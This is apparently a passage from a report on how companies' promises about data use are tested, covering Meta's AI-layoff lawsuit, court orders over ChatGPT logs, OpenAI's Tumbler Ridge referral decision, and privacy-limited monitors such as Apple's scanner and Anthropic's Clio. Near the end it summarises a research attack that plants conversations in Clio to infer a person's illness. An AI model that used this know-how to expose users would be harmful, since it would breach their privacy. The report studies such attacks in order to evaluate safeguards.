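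| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What Meta says | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the people to lay off? | AI systems scored, ranked and selected them | Human business leaders chose them | Unresolved |
| Did MCI recordings affect the choice? | Keystroke and activity data did | They are not among the criteria it listed | Unresolved |
| Did AI-usage figures affect the choice? | Yes, through dashboards and reviews | They are not among the criteria it listed, but past ratings are | Unresolved |
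| Could staff across the company open MCI data? | Yes, including private conversations and performance data | It suspended the programme after the discovery | Wide access, though not who looked at the data |

### What the judge has decided

Like most American workers, the plaintiffs had agreed to take disputes with their employer to arbitration, a private process that replaces a lawsuit. They therefore asked the court only to block their dismissals until after an independent audit of the selection process. Their agreements allow such requests under a narrow exception normally used to stop the theft of trade secrets, according to a Reuters analysis carried by Euronext.

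Judge William Orrick refused an emergency order on 17 July. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions" but had not shown they were likely to win, because Meta's account contradicted theirs and nobody had yet tested it. He wrote that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened". He also thought arbitrators could later compensate them for lost pay and health cover. He was troubled, however, about four plaintiffs with work visas sponsored by Meta, who might have to leave the country within 60 days, and he ordered Meta to explain their selection.

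At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said he was also unlikely to grant a longer-lasting injunction (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). The evidence so far had not persuaded him that the plaintiffs would probably win, and he thought they could ask for their audit in arbitration. Meta had argued two weeks earlier that the plaintiffs had already filed individual arbitration cases. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) discussed the same lawsuit in October.

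These rulings leave the central question open. Orrick wrote that arbitration would have to include discovery to test whether Meta's witnesses were credible (Black, 2026, *Wave of the Future*). An arbitrator could order Meta to produce its selection records, which would be much better evidence than either side has offered so far.

But other employees might never learn the result. Arbitration is confidential, and Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026) quotes a lawyer who points out that a worker who proved a system discriminatory could not share the evidence with colleagues. This seriously hinders anyone trying to find out whether Meta keeps its promises, though arbitration may well be faster and cheaper than court for one person seeking back pay, as companies argue. If Meta broke its word and lost 26 cases in private, L in the inequality would include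 the compensation but little of the damage to its reputation.

Even a public judgment might not settle whether Meta kept its promise to use the recordings only to train AI, because the plaintiffs are suing under discrimination, disability and leave laws. They could win by showing that a rating counted their absence against them, whatever data went into it. Meta could win by showing that it corrected every score for leave, even if it had built those scores from the recordings.

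### What could an employee have checked?

At every stage, Meta's employees had to rely mostly on what the company told them.

| Stage | What an employee could check | What an employee had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, April | Meta's stated purpose and some of the approved apps | The privacy review, the safeguards and who could see the data |
| Layoffs, May | Their own past ratings | Which data had shaped the ratings and the final list |
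| Pause button, June | Whether Meta had granted them a pause or exemption | What Meta did with earlier recordings |
| Discovery of open access, June | That colleagues could reach the data | Who had actually looked |
| Suspension, since June | Meta's statement that recording had stopped | Whether Meta had deleted the data or trained models on them |

Meta's employees, like H&M's, got their best look at the data because of a mistake. Such mistakes reveal what an employer has collected, but they are a bad way to check a promise because they also expose the people the promise was meant to protect.

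Benjamin Granger, a workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics, told Human Resources Director that listening to employees differs from monitoring them in openness and consequences. An employer that listens, he said, tells people what it collects, looks only at aggregates and punishes nobody. Meta met part of this standard by announcing its programme, but employees cannot easily verify that the data has no consequences for them. Granger also said that employers can predict who will perform well or leave much better if they combine behavioural data with surveys and written comments. Qualtrics sells such tools, but if he is right, Meta has a lasting incentive to use the data for managing staff as well as for training AI.

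An outside auditor could have checked much of what employees could not. With access to the storage system, the auditor could have confirmed who could open the recordings, and would probably have found the open database before an engineer did. To check for secondary use, the auditor would also have needed to trace what went into the ratings and layoff lists, because auditing MCI alone would have missed any use of token counts.

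### What backs such promises in the United States

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason that the law does not forbid. Federal law has no general equivalent of the GDPR's purpose limitation rule. An employer therefore needs no permission to appraise its staff openly by their use of AI. Employees judged by a token dashboard would have the same reason to pad their usage as those under the medical-device company's query quota. The dashboard would also penalise someone who solved a problem with one good prompt, or who was in hospital.

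Anti-discrimination law limits this practice only in some cases. It forbids some measures that look neutral but harm a protected group more than others and are not necessary for the job. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that counting leave as low performance harms women more than men. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, according to Ortutay and Olson, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has dropped some of them. Workers can still sue on their own, but they face the problem of proof that Orrick described.

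California, where Meta has its headquarters, gives employees more protection through the California Consumer Privacy Act, which has covered their data since 2023. The act requires larger businesses to tell people why they are collecting personal data and restricts uses incompatible with the disclosed purposes. This is similar to the European rule, and it could make a promise like Meta's legally binding if the company's official privacy notice to staff contained the same limit.

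But an employee can't sue over a forbidden new use, because the act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. It leaves enforcement to the state's privacy agency and attorney general. Neither is present when the company decides on layoffs, so p in the inequality depends on whether someone inside the company reports the forbidden use.

The plaintiffs also rely on California's regulations on automated-decision systems in employment, which took effect on 1 October 2025 and which the state's Civil Rights Department enforces. These prohibit employers from using such systems to discriminate. They also cover software that only helps a person decide, so Meta's statement that people made the decisions would not exempt it. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years, so a worker who sues late may still find evidence. But the regulations do not stop an employer from ranking everyone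 by keystrokes, as long as the ranking does not discriminate.

Separate regulations under the privacy act give businesses until 1 January 2027 to start notifying people before using automated technology for major decisions about them, including dismissals. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or nearly replaces a human decision, so an employer could avoid them by having a manager with real authority review each recommendation. That review would be a safeguard if the manager knew what had gone into the performance rating, but a manager who sees only the rating can't tell whether it came from a colleague's judgement or a count of tokens.

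## Chat logs at AI companies: courts and police

Companies that run AI chatbots store conversations about illnesses, business plans and failing marriages, and promise to limit how they use these records. Those limits can fail without anyone breaking a rule. A court can order the company to keep chats or hand them over, or the company can decide to report a user to the police. Both have happened at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A company can also change its terms, as OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has done.

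### An order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI normally erases deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence in copyright lawsuits against OpenAI, ordered it to keep all logs of its models' output that it would normally have deleted, and to store them separately. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models, and other publishers had brought similar cases. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and the best evidence was in the chats.

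OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains which data the order covered. (The API is the channel through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.)

| Type of use | When OpenAI normally deletes the data | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Chats deleted by Free, Plus, Pro and Team users | Within 30 days | OpenAI had to keep them |
| Ordinary API requests | After 30 days | OpenAI had to keep them |
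| Chats deleted by ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu users | Within 30 days | Exempt |
| API requests under a "zero data retention" agreement | It never stores them | Nothing to keep |

OpenAI technically kept its promise, because its policy allows it to keep deleted chats when the law requires it. An American company that is sued must suspend routine deletion of records that might be evidence. If a promise to customers could cancel that duty, any firm could get rid of inconvenient records by promising in advance to destroy them. The users had no say because they weren't parties to the case, and OpenAI could only appeal or disobey.

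OpenAI appealed, but in June 2025 the district judge, Sidney Stein, kept the order in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He thought it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. On that reasoning, deleting a chat makes it more interesting as evidence. But the order also covered everyone who had deleted a chat for any other reason.

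OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement with the publishers, described in MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In October it said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open this data, and only to meet legal obligations. An American who deleted a chat in June 2025 could reasonably have expected it to be gone by the end of July, but OpenAI was still storing it in October and gave no date for deleting it.

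OpenAI and the publishers dispute whether OpenAI fully obeyed the order. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) says that OpenAI went on deleting chats after 13 May, and that it had to replace more than a million of the conversations selected for a later sample because it had deleted the originals. If that is true, some users got the deletion OpenAI had promised them only because it disobeyed the order. Wang said in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied. OpenAI replied to the motion in August that the publishers were mischaracterising events and routine legal practice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

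OpenAI said publicly that it was fighting the order to protect its users' privacy. It may well have been sincere, but it also stood to gain if possible evidence against it disappeared. The company's interests happened to match its users' interests in this case, and users can't count on that in every lawsuit.

OpenAI had no record of past requests from customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, so no order could make it produce one. This protection is very strong for past requests and somewhat weaker for future ones. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search engine for shared files, to start saving visitor data that its servers had held only briefly in memory. A similar order could make an AI company start recording requests, unless it had built a system in which it never had a readable log to save.

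### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read chats, and first asked for 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million. In autumn 2025, OpenAI tried to narrow its offer further, telling the court that it could search for chats that shared strings of words with the publishers' articles and make the potentially relevant ones available (OpenAI, 2025).

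This would have exposed far fewer people's conversations. But Wang thought that chats containing none of the publishers' text could also be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Someone who sees only the matches can't tell how rare copying is. She ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

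Wang relied on three safeguards for users, as National Law Review reports:

- The sample was small compared with the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI held.
- OpenAI would remove identifying details.
- A protective order limited what the publishers could do with the chats.

The sample also left out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, so it did not give the publishers the deleted chats that OpenAI had been reluctant to keep.

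The second safeguard was hard to get right. When OpenAI handed over the sample in December 2025, software had blacked out more than 19 billion passages, or over a thousand per conversation. OpenAI called this "intentionally robust", but Wang called the result "unusable", and the company produced a version with fewer redactions in January. This is another case of the bundling problem. A user who asks for help with a letter to her landlord may mention her street, her illness and her child's school. The software can't always tell which details would identify her, so it may leave in enough for a stranger to work out who she is, or remove so much that the conversation is useless as evidence.

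The protective order is itself a fairly credible use limit, because lawyers who used the chats for anything it did not allow would risk punishment by a judge already watching the case closely. But Wang could also increase the number of chats OpenAI had to produce. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she ordered another 88 million, created before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. Together, the two orders covered 108 million chats, close to the 120 million the publishers had originally wanted.

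So far the first sample seems to have helped OpenAI at least as much as the publishers. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief of 23 October 2026 in which OpenAI said its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The publishers say that OpenAI's deletions and substitutions skewed the sample, and they want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the chats. They also say that OpenAI had tools for searching chats for their articles while telling the court that it had none.

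Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, as of early November, the court had not decided whether training on the articles was lawful. Whatever the court decides, lawyers have already obtained millions of conversations from people who were not involved in the dispute.

### When the police ask

OpenAI's policy on government requests lets it disclose user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). The company publishes half-yearly counts, and the figures below come from its reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 and from its *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026. "Content" means what users and ChatGPT wrote, and "non-content" means other data about an account.

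| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 (data disclosed for 43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Content requests rose about elevenfold in eighteen months, which suggests that detectives have learned to ask for chat logs. The requests are still very rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so police are very unlikely to read an ordinary user's chats this way. OpenAI does not hand over everything. In late 2025, it disclosed data for only one of ten emergency requests.

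These figures leave out cases in which OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative because a user seems violent, and OpenAI publishes no count of those. It does disclose that it sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US clearinghouse for such reports in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material that they become aware of, but companies can mostly decide for themselves whether to report a possible murderer.

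### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's automated systems look for signs that a user is breaking the company's rules, for instance by planning an attack. They pass suspicious accounts to human reviewers, who decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police.

In June 2025 these systems flagged an account belonging to a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but managers decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that has sued OpenAI, and its version of events relies on press reports. OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered a referral to the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not tell anyone outside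 the company.

In February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to police, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public, and then gave that account to the police.

OpenAI's threshold for a referral had been "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not seen credible and imminent planning. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user might never discuss an attack's target, means and timing in a chat. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI would have reported the account under the new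 criteria.

The letter describes some of these changes as several months old, so OpenAI had apparently begun to lower its threshold before the shooting. The company then promised the Canadian government a direct contact for the police and better detection of banned users who come back.

No rule prevented any of this. OpenAI had always reserved the right to report users, so it could report more of them just by lowering its threshold for how dangerous a user had to seem. For users, that threshold is the limit on reporting, and someone who wrote about violent fantasies in early 2025 could not have known how far OpenAI would later lower it.

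### Should companies report more?

The Tumbler Ridge case is a strong argument for reporting. OpenAI's staff had seen enough to ban the user, and perhaps nobody else knew what she had typed. The ban closed only one account. Police could have checked whether she had access to guns or had threatened anyone, which a company reviewer can't do. Many American states require or allow therapists to warn others when a patient makes a serious threat, and it is hard to see why a company that reads such a threat should not report it.

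But a therapist has met the patient, while a reviewer sees only text, which might come from a novelist, a bored teenager or someone in despair who would never hurt anyone. The problem is much worse because real threats are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning a killing, and that the company's process catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. The company would report 90 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one report in a hundred would concern a real threat. If better review cut the rate of wrongful flags to one in a million, there would be about 100 false reports, and nearly half of all reports would be right.

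False reports to the police can harm people. According to Edelson, OpenAI has said that officers arriving unannounced could cause a young person "distress". A visit by armed police to someone in a mental-health crisis can do much worse harm. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

The other worry is that people will stop confiding in chatbots. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before he tells a doctor, and the chatbot could encourage him to get help. If he expects a police report, he may say nothing or use a model that runs on his own computer, where no company will see the threat. There is little direct evidence of how many people would do this. Pilots largely stopped reporting near misses when the FAA withdrew their immunity, whereas few people left TraceTogether after learning that police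 could use its data. A person confiding in a chatbot seems closer to the pilots, because he can easily keep quiet and has a lot to lose by speaking.

The disagreement would shrink considerably if a report did not have to lead to a police visit. After the shooting, talks between OpenAI and the Canadian government reportedly centred on having Canadian experts assess flagged chats before anyone notified the police, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. This would probably reduce false reports, but more people would read the chats, which is the recursive oversight problem.

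### What Canadian law might add

CIPPIC argues that promises like OpenAI's need to be backed by enforceable legal duties. Outsiders have about as much trouble checking a promise to report dangerous users as a promise not to report them.

The government has so far responded with *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), introduced on 10 June. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot covered by the bill would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The bill as introduced does not require the company to tell the police. The company would have to describe its criteria for telling them, "if any", and a company with no criteria could comply by saying it has none.

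The bill would still fill a gap in the published figures. Companies would have to tell a new regulator how many times they had notified the police, which agencies they had notified and in what circumstances. They would then publish a version that left out the circumstances and anything that could prejudice an investigation. The government could also add measures by regulation for users who express violent intentions, so a reporting duty might come later without a new act of parliament. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) criticises the bill for leaving dozens of important questions to regulations.

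Critics fear that companies will overreact. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece in the Epoch Times, points to unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. A company that could be fined for missing a threat, but not for making a needless report, would have good reason to report more people regardless of its privacy policy.

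The bill is not yet law. In early December 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left, and it will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The minister mentioned Tumbler Ridge in defending the bill, but much of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

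British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share the attacker's chats with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). She also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company is challenging that order too (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

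OpenAI may have sound legal reasons to withhold the chats, but without them outsiders can't judge whether its reviewers made a reasonable mistake in June 2025 or ignored an obvious danger. The flag, meant to stop harmful use, could now be used as evidence against OpenAI. A company might respond to that risk by reporting more users, or by keeping fewer records of the warnings it decided not to pass on.

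### A change of terms at Anthropic

A company can change its terms to allow new uses of chats, without a court order or an emergency. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not normally train its models on chats from the consumer versions of its chatbot, Claude. It then announced new terms that allowed training on these chats unless the user refused. If a user allowed training, Anthropic would keep their chats for up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. The change also covered coding sessions from consumer accounts, but not business customers or the API.

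Anthropic made this change fairly openly. It notified users, let them refuse, gave them until early October to decide, and excluded old conversations from training unless the user reopened them. But the notice had the switch for allowing training on by default, so someone who quickly clicked through it agreed without making a deliberate choice. And a person who had discussed her divorce in the spring could make that whole conversation available for training by asking one more question in it in November.

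Longer storage also matters to people who don't mind helping to train a model. If Anthropic keeps a chat for five years, courts and police can seek it throughout that time, unless the user deletes it first. The new terms weakened protection against compelled access, although Anthropic wanted the data only to improve its models and safety systems.

### What American law enforces

Federal law in the United States mostly punishes companies for breaking promises about how they will use data, rather than for using it in new ways. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company deceives its customers if it promises to use data only for security and then uses it to sell advertising, but usually not if it announces the new purpose, asks for consent and applies that purpose to new data.

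Data that a company has already collected get somewhat more protection. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, for renting out customer data it had collected under a promise not to share them. Rewriting its privacy policy afterwards did not excuse the company. In 2024 the agency warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of data could also be unfair or deceptive. Anthropic avoided most of this risk by asking users before putting their data to new uses.

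The penalty against Twitter shows how the rule works when a company breaks its word. Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, for example by texting them a login code. More than 140 million people provided this information, and from May 2013 to September 2019 Twitter also let advertisers use it to target ads at those users. Twitter disclosed the practice in October 2019, calling it inadvertent, and agreed in May 2022 to pay $150 million.

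The penalty was large, but it came to little more than a dollar per user. The misuse ran for over six years, and the penalty came nine years after it began. In the inequality, p was low because users could not see why an advertisement had reached them. The long delay also weakened the deterrent, as it did with Amazon's fine in France.

Twitter might have paid even less if this had been its first offence, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception and can only order it to stop. Twitter was already under a 2011 order, issued after earlier security failures, that barred it from misrepresenting how it protected users' information. State attorneys general can sometimes seek penalties for a first offence under their own laws, but individual users can't sue under the FTC's statute.

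The focus on deception also gives companies a reason to promise less. Twitter got into trouble because it had told users that their phone numbers were for security. If it had said from the start that it would use them "to improve our services, including advertising", it could have used them in much the same way with far less legal risk, though fewer people might have provided their numbers.

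## Monitors designed to reveal only part of what they see

OpenAI protects its zero-retention customers by storing nothing. Most monitoring can't work that way, because finding abusive images or a misused AI agent requires examining the content somewhere. A compromise is to let software examine everything but pass very little on to people, which is one way to achieve structured transparency. Apple, Anthropic and several Chinese state bodies have designed systems like this. The designs make some kinds of misuse very hard, but the operator can usually still change what the software looks for.

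### What twenty yes-or-no answers can reveal

Suppose a chatbot company seals its users' conversations in a system where nobody can read them. Staff can only ask a monitor questions, and it answers yes or no. On average, each answer gives at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a coin toss.

An official wants to find the one user, out of about a million, who talked about leaking a document. He first asks whether that user's account number is in the upper half of the range. Either answer rules out half the accounts. He then asks the same question about the remaining half, and so on. With n questions he can tell apart 2ⁿ people. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty answers are enough to identify the user, and thirty-three would be enough to identify anyone on Earth.

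If he already suspects someone, he can ask whether that person talked about the leak. The one-bit limit is an average over the possible answers, and an unlikely "yes" reveals much more. If he thought the chance of a "yes" was one in a thousand, that answer would give him about ten bits.

Short answers therefore protect people little if the official can ask whatever he likes. It helps more to fix the questions in advance, limit their number and refuse any that concern only a few people. A monitor that could only report whether any agent had deleted a customer database that day would reveal little about most employees, even after years.

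### Apple's photo scanner

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The scanner would check only whether each photo matched an image on a list. Apple (2021) described the design in a security review, and a slightly simplified version follows.

1. Child-safety organisations give Apple digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple keeps only the fingerprints that organisations under at least two different governments have supplied. It encrypts this list and builds it into the phone's operating system.
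2. When someone uploads a photo, the phone calculates the photo's fingerprint, which stays the same if someone resizes or crops the image.
3. The phone compares the fingerprint with the encrypted list but cannot tell whether they match. It uploads the photo with a "safety voucher", which contains the encrypted result and a reduced copy of the photo.
4. Apple's servers can open the matching vouchers only if the account has more than a set number of matches, initially about 30. They learn nothing about the other photos.
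5. Apple's reviewers look at the reduced copies. If they confirm abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation, which works with the police.

Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that Apple built the threshold into the cryptography of its system for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In effect, each match would give the server one piece of a key, and the server could not work out the key until it had enough pieces, just as one point is not enough to fix a straight line. Phones would also add fake vouchers so that Apple could not count the matches of an account below the threshold.

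The threshold was there to protect innocent people from false matches. Apple tested the fingerprints on 100 million ordinary photos and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, and promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would stay below one in a trillion. If false matches are independent of each other, a threshold of 30 keeps that promise even for someone with five million photos. (They may not be independent, since a person might take twenty nearly identical pictures of the same scene.)

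Apple reserved the right to change the threshold after more testing. At the error rate it had measured, a threshold of seven would have kept the one-in-a-trillion promise for a library of a million photos. So Apple could have lowered the threshold a long way without breaking that promise.

Someone might also try to frame a user by sending harmless-looking pictures altered to produce false matches. According to the security blog Educated Guesswork, Apple's answer was to check the opened images against a second, independent fingerprint before any person saw them.

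### Who controls the list?

This mathematics doesn't depend on what the pictures show, so the same system could find copies of a protest poster if someone added its fingerprint to the list. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a report by fourteen security researchers, raised this as a central objection. They wrote that "only policy decisions" kept such scanning from spreading to other material that interests governments, and that only the lack of a software update kept it from spreading to text, voice or video. They expected courts to be asked to block intimate images shared without consent, and then material that allegedly infringed copyright.

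Apple had already tried to answer part of this objection. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that Apple first announced a list from a single American clearinghouse and added the rule about multiple countries after criticism. Every user would get the same list, so Apple could not give a dissident a special one. Apple would also publish a fingerprint of the whole list, which users could compare with the one on their phone. An outside auditor could check that Apple had combined the organisations' lists correctly. If a poster got onto the list anyway, Apple's reviewers would see that it was not child abuse and would not report it.

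These safeguards would have made a secret change quite difficult. But two allied governments could each get an organisation to supply the same image. The published fingerprint would show that the list had changed, as it would after any routine update, but not which images were new. The auditor would have to trust the organisations about what the images showed. A government could also act openly, by passing a law requiring Apple to search for and report other material. Apple promised to refuse such demands, so users would have had to rely on a promise that a legislature could override.

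Apple postponed the scanner in early September 2021 and had scrapped it by 2023, according to updates to the blog post *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*. Explaining its decision to a child-safety group in August 2023, Apple said that scanning for one type of content could open the way to bulk surveillance. This was very close to the objection it had tried to answer two years earlier.

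Giving up the scanner meant losing a tool that might have found people who collected abuse images while revealing nothing about the photos of nearly everyone else. Abelson and colleagues doubted that it would catch many criminals, because knowledgeable ones could evade it. That is plausible for careful offenders, but many offenders are presumably careless. The stronger argument against the scanner is that it would have put a general search tool on hundreds of millions of phones, with only law and company policy to limit its use.

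### Clio: reading every conversation, reporting on groups

Anthropic wanted to know what people use its chatbot for without having staff read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the tool the company built for this.

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
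2. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups similar answers together.
3. The system drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Another model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

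If someone asks Claude how to tell her employer about her epilepsy, the first step might record that the user wanted advice on disclosing a medical condition at work. An analyst would see only the group's description and size.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 5,000 conversations. About 10 percent of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. The first step reduced that share to about 1.5 percent, and the test found no such information in the final descriptions. An AI model did the grading, and it had correctly judged 98 percent of 1,237 trial examples. These results are good evidence that the layers remove most private information, but they can't rule out rare leaks among millions of conversations.

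Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules, with some of these protections switched off. These safety runs have no minimum group size and skip the final privacy check, and staff can link the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic limits this access to a small number of authorised people. In one case, the tool found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

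Anthropic probably couldn't ban a spam network if it could see only a description of the group. But this means that Clio's privacy protections are settings that Anthropic chooses for each purpose. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense would hardly stop an operator from asking many questions. Clio also does not protect the original conversations from a court order.

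### Outside researchers and a disputed audit

In 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions but never saw the conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the questions, and the company first tested them on a public collection of chats. This review may protect users as much as the software does, because a badly chosen question can expose people even when the answers are short.

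When a study reveals violations of Anthropic's rules, the company also passes the grouped data to its safety team, a practice it has disclosed. Grouped data do not identify anyone by themselves, but a study of how people feel when they use Claude could give the safety team a reason to start a run that does identify accounts.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a privacy audit of the published results. Specialists at Imperial College London, given two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, tried to identify users but failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source software project, because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic said this identified no person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

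The appendix also shows how someone can sometimes recover a number that Anthropic has hidden. Suppose 70 conversations in a group of 100 show low frustration, 29 show medium frustration, and Anthropic hides the number showing high frustration because it is too small. A reader can still work out that the number is one. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. That is reasonable for a single number, but someone could combine several such results, as with the official's twenty answers.

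In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a harder case, in which an outsider adds conversations to the data to learn a particular person's illness from the published descriptions. They ran their own copy of Clio on public chats mixed with invented medical conversations. The outsider already knew the person's age, sex and one symptom. When the copy used Claude models, the attack found the right illness in 39 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for guessing from the known facts. In a larger test with 100,000 chats, where the outsider knew five symptoms, the attack gave an answer for only 2 percent of the targets, but every answer was correct.

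Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It reveals the dates of a study only afterwards, so the attacker would not know when to plant conversations, and those conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening the tool to outsiders gives researchers and their acquaintances the motive and the inside knowledge to try. They also think an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

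Anthropic is probably right that an ordinary user faces little risk. The test always included the target's conversation in the data, whereas a real study would usually leave it out. But the Imperial College audit examined published results and did not test planted conversations, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

A mathematical guarantee would be better than either side's estimate. Bluemke and colleagues explain that differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of randomness to results, can strictly limit how much anyone could learn about one person. Clio's designers found such guarantees hard to apply to written descriptions. But Annamalai and colleagues point to a newer system, Urania, that provides formal guarantees, so the difficulty no longer fully justifies leaving them out.

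### Private Cloud Compute: a server its owner can't read

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The service is not a monitor, but a monitor could run on a similar system. An ordinary cloud company can promise not to read what its servers process, but its engineers can usually log in and look. Apple tried to build servers that its own staff could not look into, and to let each phone check this before sending anything.

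Suppose someone asks her phone to summarise a long email from her doctor.

1. The phone finds a group of servers that could handle the request. Each server has a certificate, backed by a key sealed in its hardware, that includes a fingerprint of the exact software it is running.
2. The phone looks for that fingerprint in a public log of approved software. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove or alter old ones without detection.
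3. If the fingerprint is in the log, the phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
4. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
5. A server decrypts the email, writes the summary, returns it and deletes both.

Engineers cannot log in to the servers remotely, and only kinds of technical record specified in advance can leave them. Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can examine it, and pays them for finding serious flaws.

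This design deals with two problems that Clio leaves open. Apple has no store of past requests for a court to demand. To start saving emails, Apple would have to install different software on its servers, and phones would reject that software's fingerprint until Apple added it to the public log. The design raises C in the inequality because Apple must rebuild the system before it can misuse the data. It also raises p because researchers may notice the change.

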